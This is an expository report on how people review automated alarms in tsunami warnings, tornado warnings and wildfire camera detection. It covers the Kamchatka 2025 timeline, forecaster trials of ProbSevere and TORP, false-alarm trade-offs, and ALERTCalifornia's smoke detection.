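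The duty scientists cancelled the alert after 65 minutes. According to the official text in Sierra Daily News' *Tsunami Alert Cancelled After Major Earthquake Near Eureka California* (2024), a center cancels only after sea-level data confirm that no destructive tsunami will arrive, or that the waves have subsided. Confirming that there is no tsunami takes longer than detecting one, because scientists have to wait until it would have reached the gauges. It is unclear whether they needed the full hour in this case, but after ten minutes they could not have known that the danger had passed.

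### Kamchatka, July 2025: a magnitude that kept rising

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka on July 29, 2025, was the world's largest since 2011. The timeline below draws on McCreery's two presentations, *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* and *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, a Russian presentation, *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*, and JMA's *Earthquake off the East Coast of the Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia, July 30, 2025* (2025).

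| Time after earthquake | Event |
|---:|---|
| 6 min | Russia issues a warning, with the magnitude at 7.0 |
| 10 min | PTWC estimates 8.0, reports a threat to Russia and Japan, and puts Hawaii on watch |
| 13 min | JMA issues an advisory, for waves of up to 1 m |
| 35 min | The tsunami peaks at the nearest deep-ocean sensor |
| 52 min | PTWC raises the magnitude to 8.7 and forecasts wave heights |
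| 76 min | JMA raises its advisory to a warning, for waves of up to 3 m |
| 78 min | PTWC raises Hawaii's watch to a warning |
| 5 h 45 min | The tsunami reaches Hawaii |

NOAA says such low first estimates are common for large earthquakes. The fault kept breaking for more than 200 seconds and released energy fastest about two minutes in (Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami*, 2025). Russia's first estimate implied about one five-hundredth of the energy actually released. It still led to a warning because the threshold for nearby earthquakes was low enough, so people on the closest coast didn't have to wait for the correction.

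JMA used PTWC's magnitude for both its advisory and its later warning. The Alaska center's first two messages gave the same magnitudes, 8.0 and then 8.7. Under US rules, one center normally copies the other's earthquake data, which prevents contradictory messages. But the three centers then share any error in the estimate, much as three of the Nevada stations shared a communications fault.

PTWC's scientists used the W phase to correct the magnitude after 52 minutes. JMA upgraded its advisory 24 minutes later, almost an hour before it first published wave observations. The highest wave it measured was 1.4 meters, so the original advisory would have been too weak. Authorities issued evacuation orders for more than 1.9 million people (Kim, 2025, *Tsunami Warning Across Japan*).

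Hawaii was far enough away for PTWC to check the threat before issuing a warning. It first issued a watch, which tells people to prepare, and raised it to a warning only after the deep-ocean sensor had confirmed a major tsunami. That left almost four and a half hours to evacuate the state's coasts, which takes about three. The tsunami reached 1.74 meters on Maui, well above the one-meter threshold for a warning. The same procedure would have been too slow for Kamchatka, so a single center needs different rules for near and distant coasts.

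The National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska also used sea-level data to adjust its alerts for the US mainland. It cancelled the watch for part of Alaska after two hours. Two hours later it upgraded the alert for the far north of California to a warning, and Crescent City then recorded a tsunami measuring 1.18 meters.

The revised forecasts still had errors. In a survey of the countries involved by the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the UN body that coordinates Pacific warnings, the Solomon Islands called its forecast of one to three meters a false alarm. French Polynesia thought PTWC's forecast was too high, mostly because of the earthquake model behind it. McCreery notes that the forecast with the best match to the deep-ocean sensors assumed the wrong kind of fault movement. A forecast can therefore match several sensors well and still have an error that matters elsewhere.

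### What AI and faster methods add

A detailed simulation of coastal flooding can take half an hour on an ordinary computer, but neural networks trained on such simulations produce a forecast in under a second. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (2026) applies generative AI to forecasts that express uncertainty as probabilities, which could help a scientist choose between an advisory and a warning.

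Some of the fastest methods involve no machine learning. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting in Cascadia from sparse offshore pressure observations* (2026) combines precomputed physical models with seabed pressure readings and tests the method on two simulated earthquakes on the Cascadia fault, off the Pacific Northwest. A laptop produced forecasts less than a second after receiving the data, with errors of about 20%. By comparison, JMA's first forecast for Iwate in 2011 was about 65% too low. However, the method needs 175 seabed sensors that nobody has installed, and simulated readings are easier to interpret than real ones.

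The long delays in the three cases above came from waiting for data, not from slow computers. JMA lacked usable seismic data in 2011, the Alaska center had to wait for a wave that never came in 2024, and PTWC needed a better magnitude in 2025. Even a forecast that takes one second to compute cannot begin until the tsunami passes over a sensor. More sensors close to the fault would shorten that wait. In November 2024, JMA began using a new seabed network off southwestern Japan, which raised the number of offshore points in its bulletins from 232 to 250 and lets it update warnings there earlier.

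Neither JMA nor the US centers describe AI as part of their warning procedure. JMA still uses its library of simulations for first warnings, and consults simulations run during the event when it updates or cancels those warnings. US rules allow the centers to issue significant experimental forecasts during a tsunami only after formal approval, and the forecasts must be labeled as experimental.

Under US procedures, a duty scientist also reviews the machine alarm before the first bulletin goes out. JMA publishes less about what its staff check in those two or three minutes. Automatic release might be justified for places like Toyama, where the tsunami arrives almost as soon as the warning and a scientist can do little more than confirm that the earthquake is real. But that confirmation has some value. When JMA's automatic earthquake system mistakenly reported a magnitude 9.9 in October 2026,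 the agency issued no tsunami warning. The tsunami software may have located the earthquake correctly by itself, so this is only indirect evidence that review prevented a second false alert.

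## Tornado warnings: forecasters working with algorithms

Tornadoes, like tsunamis from nearby earthquakes, leave only minutes to decide whether to issue a warning. A tsunami center's duty scientist usually responds to a machine alarm, but a tornado forecaster watches the radar directly and can issue a warning without one. Tornado forecasters can therefore catch tornadoes that the software misses, as well as reject its false alarms.

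### How a forecaster decides

Local offices of the National Weather Service issue tornado warnings for their own areas. Their main evidence is Doppler radar, which measures how fast rain and hail are moving toward or away from the antenna. If strong motion toward the radar appears right beside strong motion away from it, the air there is rotating. The radar may also detect objects too irregular to be rain, which can mean a tornado is already throwing debris into the air. A forecaster can issue a warning based on radar or a report from a trained spotter.

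The forecaster then draws a polygon around the area at risk, sets how long the warning lasts, and sends it. Under the current system, forecasters can trim this polygon but cannot add to it, so a storm that moves out of it needs a new warning. The radar beam rises as it travels, so it passes over rotation near the ground in distant storms. Places with better low-level radar coverage tend to have higher hit rates and fewer false alarms.

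Forecasters have had automatic detectors since the 1990s but rely little on them. *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites evaluations in which the older tornado algorithm found only about 5% to 17% of tornadic rotations. A companion algorithm for larger rotating updrafts produced many false detections. When 35 participants tested a replacement for it in 2019, the great majority said they did not use the old algorithm at work. They distrusted it because of its false alarms, disliked its display, and had learned in training to base warnings on the radar data.

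If the rules had required a machine alarm before every warning, as in the model of two detectors in series, forecasters could hardly have warned of more than 17% of tornadoes. By reading the radar themselves, they warned of about two-thirds in advance during the 2000s. An operator who can issue a warning without an alarm is valuable when the machine misses most events, but that operator has to keep watching every storm.

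### What machine learning adds

The most established machine-learning guidance is ProbSevere, which NOAA developed with the Cooperative Institute for Meteorological Satellite Studies (CIMSS) in Wisconsin. The software outlines each storm on radar and estimates the probability that it will soon produce severe weather, updating about every two minutes. The first version was a simple statistical classifier. The version CIMSS described for a 2021 experiment uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees draw on satellite, radar, lightning and weather-model data, and a neural network supplies some of the satellite information. Separate outputs cover hail, wind and tornadoes.

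The Tornado Probability Algorithm (TORP) is a proposed replacement for the old tornado detector. It finds places where the wind changes sharply over a short distance, extracts the radar data within 2.5 kilometers of each, and estimates the probability of a tornado using a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. A forecaster can point at a detection's symbol on the map to see which measurements went into the estimate and whether they are rising or falling.

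*The Tornado Probability Algorithm* (2023) reports that the algorithm, TORP, was trained on 166,145 data points, of which 10.4% were tornadic. If tornadoes are rarer among the rotations a forecaster sees, TORP's probabilities will be too high unless someone has adjusted them for the lower base rate. For example, if only 1% of rotations on an ordinary day are tornadic, radar evidence that TORP rates at 50% implies a chance of about 8%. A forecaster who knows the day is quiet can make roughly that correction by judgment.

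Researchers can also train deep-learning models on TorNet, a public collection of labeled radar images from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A shared dataset makes detectors easier to compare, but researchers cannot use it to measure how much a detector would help a forecaster who already sees the rotation on the screen.

In 2021, 16 forecasters from the weather service and two from the US Air Force used TORP remotely over three weeks. They said it was a marked improvement on the existing algorithms and gave them more confidence in their warnings. But Sandmæl and colleagues had designed the trial to collect feedback, and it had no control group working without TORP, so it did not measure whether TORP improved the warnings.

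### Dividing the work in Oklahoma

NOAA tests new warning tools with working forecasters at its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four rounds of these tests, one each spring from 2014 to 2017. The 30 forecaster participants included three who had returned from an earlier round. They worked through archived storms replayed as if live, and through real storms as they happened. From 2015, emergency managers in another room received the forecasts and made simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens.

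Instead of a fixed polygon, each forecast was an outline that moved with the storm, with a probability of severe weather that changed over time. The forecasters could choose how much of it to leave to the software:

| Level | Who outlines the storm | Who sets its motion, probability and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Software, with changes by the forecaster |
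| 3 | Software | Software, with changes by the forecaster |
| 4 | Software | Software |

Forecasters preferred to leave storms below the severe threshold entirely to the software and the most dangerous ones entirely to people. Tornado warnings stayed manual because, in 2015, the software marked so many areas of rotation as possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted its outlines and started again. They could do this because even at the busiest moments, an office rarely has more than four or five tornado warnings in effect, which is about as many as one forecaster can maintain.

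The design of the screen strongly affected how much the forecasters relied on the software. In 2015, they worked entirely by hand on about 60% of the forecasts that could have used automation. In 2016, they let the software draw the outline in more than 80% of such forecasts. The guidance had changed little, and Karstens and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the tools. In 2016, for example, a forecaster could lose edits to an outline when sending the forecast, because a checkbox still gave the software control. The researchers fixed this the following year. How often an agency's staff override an algorithm may therefore depend as much on the software's menus as on how much they trust the algorithm.

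When forecasters worked on a forecast with the software, they changed the outline in 10% to 20% of cases, the speed or direction in 40% to 50%, and the text and the probability trend in more than 80%. Their attention to the text matched what recipients wanted, since all six emergency managers surveyed in 2017 rated the written discussion 10 out of 10 for importance. The probability ranked fifth or sixth among the elements they scored.

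In the 2016 test, every storm the software identified got an "advisory" by default, but only a forecaster could raise it to a warning. A busy forecaster would therefore delay warnings but not advisories. About two-thirds of the messages forecasters issued were warnings, but the share ranged from roughly 50% to 95% among individual forecasters, so the same storm could have received a different message from a different forecaster.

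### Were the adjusted forecasts more accurate?

The evidence is limited despite four years of testing. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* reports a controlled comparison from 2014 in which probability forecasts were more skillful than conventional warnings and falsely warned a smaller area, but the comparison covered only two hailstorms. Karstens and colleagues describe mixed results from that year's comparison between software and people. The automated probabilities could be more reliable, with less false-alarm area, but the human forecasts scored better on the usual measures of warnings.

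The 2017 round allows a closer look. Nine forecasters worked on three archived cases and issued 2,428 forecasts for 186 storms. Afterwards, researchers made two further versions of each forecast, one without any enlargement of the software's outline and one without any of the forecaster's changes to the outline or motion. They then checked which ones contained a report of severe weather:

| Version of the forecast | Share with a report inside |
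|---|---:|
| As the forecaster issued it | 75% |
| Without the enlarged outline | 69% |
| Software's outline and motion only | 70% |

The forecasters' changes cut the false alarm ratio from 30% to 25%, but almost all the gain came from making the warning outlines bigger. A larger area is more likely to contain a hailstone or a damaged roof, but more people who are in no danger also get warned. With or without the forecasters' changes, the hit rate was about 60% at the time of the event. The software did slightly better 20 to 35 minutes ahead, and the forecasters slightly better beyond 40 minutes. Such small differences could be chance, since there were only 41 severe weather reports across the three cases.

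This comparison also leaves out the forecasters' most important decision, which storms to warn about, because all three versions cover storms that forecasters had chosen. From April to June 2015, fewer than 1% of the software's storm outlines belonged to a storm with a severe weather report. When researchers limited the comparison to those storms, automatic outlines covered 80% of the reports and the weather service's real warnings covered 78%. The software could draw the warning area about as well as a forecaster once the relevant storms had been identified, but the test did not compare how well software and forecasters choose those storms.

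In 2017, the forecasters changed the software's predicted probabilities by a median of only about three percentage points. They tended to lower them more for times further ahead, as their own confidence fell. By one measure, the software's probabilities were more reliable than the forecasters'. But that measure compared both with the probabilities ProbSevere itself gave later, so a forecaster who correctly doubted ProbSevere would have scored worse.

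### Workload and trust

*Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis of Issuing Probabilistic Hazard Information* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020) measured workload in the 2016 round. After each session, nine forecasters, who had issued warnings for an average of 14 years, filled in a standard NASA questionnaire that scores workload from 0 to 100. Each forecaster handled one type of hazard at a time. The software provided outlines for severe thunderstorms and lightning but not for tornadoes.

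Tornadoes had the highest average workload, at 58, compared with 47 for lightning and 44 for severe thunderstorms. It would be easy to credit automation with the difference, but the results for the three archived cases suggest otherwise:

| Archived case | Tornadoes, no automation | Severe thunderstorms, with automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large rotating storms with tornadoes | 72 | 39 |
| Merging storms with tornadoes | 62 | 45 |
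| Scattered, short-lived storms | 40 | 48 |

In the third case, where tornadoes were not a serious threat, the forecaster without automation had the lighter workload. The software had trouble tracking storms that formed and died quickly, so its users had to correct it. Nine forecasters rotated among three hazards, so each figure rests on about three people's ratings, and only the broad pattern is informative.

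In the same sessions, forecasters spent an average of five minutes on each tornado forecast or update, compared with less than three for severe thunderstorms. Five minutes is about a third of the typical lead time of a tornado warning, but it probably overestimates the review delay in a real office, because the tool was new to the forecasters and required more detail than an ordinary warning. Karstens and colleagues found that some forecasters shortened the delay by sending the outline first and adding the text in an immediate update.

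Taking over from the software could also cause problems for forecasters. In 2016, a forecaster who corrected one feature of an outline had to maintain that feature by hand until the storm ended. When two storms merged, the software sometimes replaced the forecaster's version with a new one and deleted the attached notes without notifying anyone. These problems gave forecasters a reason to tolerate small errors. The researchers added a notice of proposed merges during the experiment and, in 2017, a way to return control to the software.

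Ling, James and colleagues (2017), in *Role of Automated Guidance when Forecasters Issuing Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, asked the 2016 participants how they used the guidance. The forecasters took it as confirmation when it agreed with their own analysis and trusted themselves when it didn't. A forecaster who always does this will never change a decision because of the software, which can only add confidence and show them sooner where to look. The forecasters relied on the software more for lightning, which they had little experience of predicting, and worried that less experienced colleagues would trust it too much. Both patterns fit the laboratory finding that expertise weakens automation bias, but nobody measured how often the forecasters or the software were right when they disagreed.

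### Thirty years of warnings

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, compiled the national record from 1986 to 2016. They counted a tornado as a hit only if the warning came before touchdown. Official statistics had long also counted warnings issued after touchdown as hits, so a system that never gave advance notice could have had a perfect hit rate.

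| Year | Warned in advance | Warned after touchdown | Never warned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2002 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Much of the early improvement probably came from the national network of Doppler radars installed in the 1990s. The hit rate was higher for more damaging tornadoes. For many years after 2000, forecasters gave advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 on the Fujita scale of damage, which runs from 0 to 5, compared with 60% to 70% of those rated 0 or 1.

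A trained person judged every warning, yet the false alarm ratio fell only slowly and was still about 75% between 2008 and 2011. Tornado forecasters evidently accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, unlike the laboratory participants who missed rare targets. Their work also differs from a search for rare targets because they seriously consider only storms that already look suspicious.

From 1986 to 2011, tornado warnings issued in advance came an average of 18.8 minutes before the tornado. This lead time showed no significant trend and hardly differed between weak and strong tornadoes. The official average still rose over the first half of the period, because it counted every tornado without advance warning as a lead time of zero and forecasters were warning of more tornadoes in advance. The rise did not mean that warnings were coming earlier.

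### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Tornado warning performance changed abruptly in 2012. Advance warnings covered an average of 66% of tornadoes from 2008 to 2011, but 53% from 2012 to 2016. Their lead time fell to 15.6 minutes, and the share of tornadoes that never got a warning rose from 25% to 35%. The false alarm ratio also fell. In *NWS Tornado Warnings*, a regional analysis of records through 2017, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019) found that false alarms and detection declined together.

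Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to analyze the change. Misses rose as false alarms fell, and the yearly results moved along a curve of constant sensitivity, which means forecasters were as good as before but had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. The tornadoes were similar in strength and duration in the two periods, so easier or harder storms do not explain the change.

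The likely reason is that reviews of the spring 2011 tornadoes, especially the one that killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia infer this connection from the timing and find the speed of the nationwide change remarkable. At about the same time, offices also shortened the typical warning from 45 minutes to 30. This must account for part of the drop in detection, because a tornado that forms 35 minutes after a warning counts as a hit under the old duration but a miss under the new one.

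Their model shows how unfavorable the exchange rate was. They assume that one in ten of the storms a forecaster seriously considers will produce a tornado, and estimate a sensitivity (d′) of between 1 and 1.35. Taking 1.2 and the observed hit rates, 1,000 such storms would turn out like this:

| | 2008–2011 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tornadoes warned in advance | 66 | 53 |
| Tornadoes not warned in advance | 34 | 47 |
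| False alarms | 194 | 117 |
| False alarm ratio | 75% | 69% |

False alarms fall by 40%, but the false alarm ratio falls by only six percentage points because correct warnings also become less frequent. Residents would hear noticeably fewer warnings, but would find them only a little more trustworthy. The hit rate falls by 13 points, about twice as much as the false alarm ratio, which is consistent with what Brooks and Correia found in the real record.

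The stricter threshold prevents about six false alarms for each tornado that loses its advance warning. It is therefore worthwhile only if an advance warning does less than about six times as much good as a false alarm does harm (see the section on arithmetic). The figure of six depends on the one-in-ten assumption, which Brooks and Correia call arbitrary.

The lost warnings, however, were mostly for weak tornadoes, which seldom kill anyone. The drop in average lead time from 18.8 minutes to 15.6 may also have caused few deaths. Brooks and Correia cite earlier work by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter which suggests that deaths fall as lead time rises to about 15 minutes, with little or no gain after that. The average could still hide harm if some households went from ten minutes of notice to five.

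Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, note that the weather service judges its warnings against fixed official goals for hit rate, false alarm ratio and lead time, whatever the tornado's intensity. A brief tornado in an empty field counts as much toward the hit rate as one that destroys a town. Setting the three goals separately also ignores the trade-off between them. Better guidance could raise sensitivity (d′). In the same model, an increase in d′ from 1.2 to 1.5 would let forecasters keep the 66% hit rate with about 124 false alarms instead of 194.

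### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The case for the stricter threshold depends heavily on how much harm false alarms do. Spending an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience, but if people start ignoring warnings because of false alarms, some of the harm will be deaths.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression to test whether tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in parts of the United States where recent warnings had more often been wrong, after adjusting for other differences. They found that tornadoes did more harm in those places. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

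Casualty counts measure the outcome that matters and do not depend on people remembering or predicting their own behavior. However, they do not show whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Poor radar coverage, for instance, is associated with both more false alarms and more missed tornadoes, so people there may die because the warning came late or not at all. A regression can adjust for lead time and housing type, but only as well as the available data allow.

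Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people how often they thought tornado warnings were false alarms and how they had responded to warnings, then compared the answers with the actual false alarm ratio in each person's county. People's definitions of a false alarm varied widely, and the actual ratio did not predict the ratio they perceived. However, people in counties with a higher actual ratio took less protective action. Family circumstances and whether people had made plans were also related to how people responded.

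The first of these findings seems to undermine the idea that people learn from false alarms, since they apparently do not know how many they have had. Differing definitions explain part of this mismatch. Officially, a warning is false if no tornado touches down inside the polygon during the set time. A resident may count a warning as false if the tornado hit the next town, or as correct if the storm brought down trees without a tornado. Sirens may also sound across a whole county when the polygon covers only a corner of it, which adds false alarms that do not appear in the official figures. As a result, two people with the same number of official false alarms can report very different experiences.

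The finding about behavior is consistent with Simmons and Sutter, and it raises the question of how the actual false alarm ratio could affect people who misjudge it. They might pick up habits from neighbors, employers or local broadcasters without keeping count. Someone who has gone to the basement five times for nothing may go more slowly the sixth time and still be unable to estimate a percentage. Alternatively, the ratio may be correlated with something else about the county that affects behavior, such as how often it has tornadoes. Reducing false alarms would change behavior only under the first explanation, and a survey taken at one time cannot easily distinguish between the two.

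Other survey evidence suggests that trust links false alarms to how people respond to warnings. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Unlike in Trainor and colleagues' data, these perceptions partly reflected the area's actual record of errors. However, respondents were reacting to a hypothetical warning, and people may overstate how sensibly they would respond to a real one. Missed tornadoes also damage trust, so a policy that reduces false alarms but causes more misses might not increase it.

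These studies measure different stages of the same process, so they disagree less than they first appear to. The findings on people's perceptions are the least consistent. Both studies that compared the actual false alarm ratio with outcomes, one using casualties and the other people's reported actions, found that a higher ratio went with worse outcomes. It is therefore reasonable to treat false alarms as harmful beyond the time people spend sheltering, although the evidence is correlational and does not give a reliable estimate of the harm per false alarm.

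It also does not settle whether the 2012 change saved lives. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons defended having fewer false alarms, arguing that tornadoes are more likely to kill people in areas where the false alarm rate is above average. But in their 2009 paper, Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the weather service could not expect to reduce casualties by accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

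## Wildfire cameras: an analyst confirms the smoke

California has more than a thousand wildfire cameras, too many for a person to watch the way a tornado forecaster watches radar during a storm. Software therefore scans the images for smoke, and an analyst checks what it flags. If the analyst confirms a fire, the first alert goes to firefighters rather than the public. Officials decide about evacuation later, if the fire threatens people.

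### From camera sweep to fire engine

ALERTCalifornia, a program at the University of California San Diego, runs the state's network of mountaintop cameras. The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (CAL FIRE) uses the network in all 21 of its emergency command centers. Burke (2026) reports in *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection* that the network has nearly 1,300 cameras and that its software processes more than 7 million images a day.

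A sweeping camera turns a full circle about every two minutes. Neal Driscoll, the program's director, told Burke that it takes 12 pictures per turn, but Axis' *Fighting damaging wildfires with smart technology*, a page by the cameras' manufacturer, quotes him as saying six. Either way, if smoke appears just after the camera has passed, the camera first photographs it about two minutes later.

Software then looks for changes between pictures. SmokeyNet, a research model that Dewangan, Pande and colleagues (2021) describe in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*, processes an image in about a twentieth of a second. Detecting a fire takes longer because the smoke is at first too small or faint to recognize. In tests on 62 recorded fires, SmokeyNet took an average of 3.1 minutes to detect one.

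When ALERTCalifornia's software finds something suspicious, staff get text messages, automated calls and on-screen alerts, according to GovTech's *California's High-Tech Approach to Preventing Wildfires*. A red box marks the spot. The analyst, usually an experienced firefighter, can turn the camera back to it, zoom in and watch it live. Most sites have two cameras, so one can keep sweeping while the analyst uses the other.

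A single camera shows only the direction of the smoke. A camera on another mountain gives a second direction, and the fire should be where the two lines cross. An error of one degree shifts a line by about 500 meters at a distance of 30 kilometers. According to Burke, the software compares camera angles before it sends the alarm. This also gives the analyst some independent evidence, since a patch of fog that looks like a plume from one side may not from the other. Once the analyst confirms a fire, its coordinates go to the local fire department.

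Mori (2026) says the system sends its alert "within minutes". Microsoft, which helps to develop the software, published the article, *The first five minutes*. None of these accounts includes how long an analyst takes to decide. A two-minute review would take about as long as one turn of the camera.

The whole chain can be fast. Just before 3 a.m. one night in 2023, a text message woke a CAL FIRE battalion chief with news of a confirmed "anomaly" on Mount Laguna, near San Diego. Crews were on their way within minutes and stopped the fire at 10 feet by 10 feet, the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* reports. The chief thought that without the alert, nobody would have noticed the fire until morning, when it might have covered hundreds of acres.

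### What looks like smoke

Fog and low cloud cause the most trouble. Dewangan and colleagues found that SmokeyNet repeatedly mistook low cloud for smoke, and that it missed one fire completely because the smoke rose behind a transmission tower. Dust, factory chimneys and sunlight reflecting off the landscape also cause false detections. In Sonoma County, steam from the Geysers geothermal field set off an earlier AI system, according to Scientific American's *AI Could Spot Wildfires Faster Than Humans*.

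An analyst has several ways to tell these apart:

| Possible cause | What the analyst can check |
|---|---|
| Fog or low cloud | Whether it drifts or fills a valley, or keeps rising from one spot as smoke does |
| Steam or chimney smoke | Whether there is a power plant, factory or hot spring at that location |
| Dust | Whether it follows a vehicle and then settles |
| Low sun or glare | Whether it is also visible from another camera |
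| Campfire or permitted burn | Whether someone has reported a planned burn there |

In the last row the machine is right about the smoke, and only local knowledge shows that it needs no fire engine.

Several of these checks depend on movement, which a single picture can't show. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, a 2026 study, measured how much movement helps a fire detector for ordinary surveillance video. Requiring the signal to persist over time cut false alarms on harmless clips from 52% to 4%, and the detector still found the fire or smoke in 23 of 24 clips. Filters that worked on single images cut false alarms from 19% to 9%, but detection fell from 90% to 54%. A wildfire camera that returns every two minutes would need another four minutes to see the same patch three times, while an analyst who stops the camera and watches live can see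 smoke move within seconds.

Software can also adjust for fog that appears at the same time each day. Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, noticed that parts of some camera views produced false alarms at the same time each day. Their program scored each part of an image from 0 to 1 and normally raised an alarm above 0.5. They changed it to take the highest score for that part at around the same hour over the previous three days, and set the new threshold halfway between that score and 1. For example, if morning fog had scored 0.4, the threshold rose to 0.7. This cut false positives by 30%, but a real fire in the same place at the same hour would also have to score above 0.7 to raise an alarm.

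### How well people recognize smoke

Dewangan and colleagues tested three members of their laboratory who were experienced in classifying smoke images. Each saw one image from each of 62 fires, along with the image before it. They recognized smoke in 74% of the images that contained it. Their other scores imply that they also reported smoke in about two of the roughly 19 clear images. On the full test set, SmokeyNet recognized 76% of the smoky images, but its reports of smoke were wrong somewhat more often than theirs.

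If analysts did no better than this, they would reject about a quarter of the real fires shown to them, instead of the 5% assumed in the worked camera example. They probably do much better, because the three testers couldn't zoom or wait, and they judged ordinary images, including the first faint traces of smoke, whereas an analyst sees only what a detector has already picked out. None of these studies measured how well analysts judge the detector's own alarms.

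A wrong rejection may also be temporary if the system sends repeat notifications, since the software can detect a growing fire again two minutes later. To avoid overwhelming reviewers, Govil and colleagues' system sent one notification and then no more for that camera until an hour had passed without detectable smoke. If a reviewer dismissed the first notification of a real fire, the system would not send another as the fire grew. A false alarm caused by a cloud could likewise block a notification about a real fire elsewhere in the same view.

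According to the Los Angeles Times, CAL FIRE officials' yes-or-no answers help train ALERTCalifornia's model. If officials mistakenly reject faint smoke, the model may learn to ignore similar smoke in later images.

### When the company checks first

Pano AI, a San Francisco company that sells camera detection to fire agencies and utilities, has its own staff review alarms before the customer sees them. Alchera, the South Korean company behind Sonoma County's earlier system, used the same arrangement. An operator had to confirm each alarm before it went to first responders, according to *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (Ranadive, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Alchera employees.

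Company reviewers filter out many false alarms, such as images of fog, before they reach fire agencies. They can cover many customers at once, so they see more real fires than a single dispatch center does, which may make them less likely to miss rare ones. But they are less likely to know about a rancher's planned burn, and they can't send a fire engine. If the agency's dispatcher also checks the alarm, it has to pass the software, the company reviewer and the dispatcher in turn. If the two human reviewers each pass 95% of real alarms and make independent errors, about 90% of real alarms get past both.

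A fire agency that receives only confirmed alarms can learn from the false ones that got through, but not from the real ones that the company's staff rejected. It would need the company's log of rejected alarms to find those.

### How many alarms are false

Govil and colleagues report that CAL FIRE and some local agencies gave up ForestWatch, an earlier commercial camera system, because it raised too many false alarms. An evaluation of the same product in Alberta, Canada, recorded more than 300 false positives a day at first, and 10 to 30 after technicians adjusted the camera settings. In Portugal, operators confirm each alarm by hand in the CICLOPE network, which covers 2.7 million hectares. According to *Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning* (Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira, 2024), the network's false alarms flooded the control centers, hid the real ones and reduced operators' trust.

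Govil and colleagues' system averaged less than one false positive per camera per day. At one per camera, a network of 1,300 cameras would produce 1,300 false positives a day, and a single analyst who spent two minutes on each would need 43 hours to review them. Split evenly among 21 command centers, they would come to about 62 a day per center, which is manageable unless fog triggers most of them in the same morning.

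The same system was field-tested on 65 cameras over nine days in October 2019. Dewangan and colleagues point out that only 21% of its notifications showed smoke from real fires, and that the researchers who tested it didn't report how many fires it missed.

False-alarm rates measured on test images are a poor guide to this workload. Alchera's model wrongly reported smoke in 7.5% of smoke-free test images. At that rate, a camera sending one smoke-free image a minute would produce 108 false detections a day. The real number was probably far lower, because test collections contain many difficult images and a system can group repeated detections of the same cloud. Comparing products therefore requires the number of false alarms per camera per day, measured over a whole season.

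Someone still has to decide which alarms were false, which can be hard. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), several supposed false alarms from hillside cameras marked a small spot near the horizon, and the researchers couldn't tell whether some of these were distant smoke that nobody had labeled. In *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024) asked five volunteers to label each image because one person's answer wasn't reliable enough.

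The state's California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force says in *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program* that the program aimed partly to reduce false positives. But neither CAL FIRE's summary of its results nor the accounts from Axis and Microsoft include the number of alarms that analysts rejected or the number of needless dispatches, so a false alarm ratio for today's California network, before or after review, can't be calculated from them.

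### Ahead of the emergency call

In the summer of 2023, CAL FIRE began testing the software in six of its units, when the network had 1,032 cameras. In nearly two months, it alerted the agency to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, the US emergency number. CAL FIRE confirmed 77 of them, or 60%, as fires. Many later accounts mention the 77 without the 128. The agency extended the software to all its command centers that September.

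The 128 could be raw machine alarms or only those that passed a first check, so the other 51 may not be the number of false alarms that analysts stopped. That would be about one a day, which is remarkably low for a thousand cameras. According to the message about the Mount Laguna fire, the anomaly "has been confirmed", which suggests that a person or a program had already filtered the alarms. How useful the analysts appear depends on which alarms the 128 includes.

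The recent figures are larger but lack that denominator. Phillip SeLegue, who heads CAL FIRE's intelligence program, told Axis that the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any 911 call. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* gives the same number without a time period. Over a year, 3,600 fires is about ten a day, the same as in the worked camera example, but from roughly ten times as many images.

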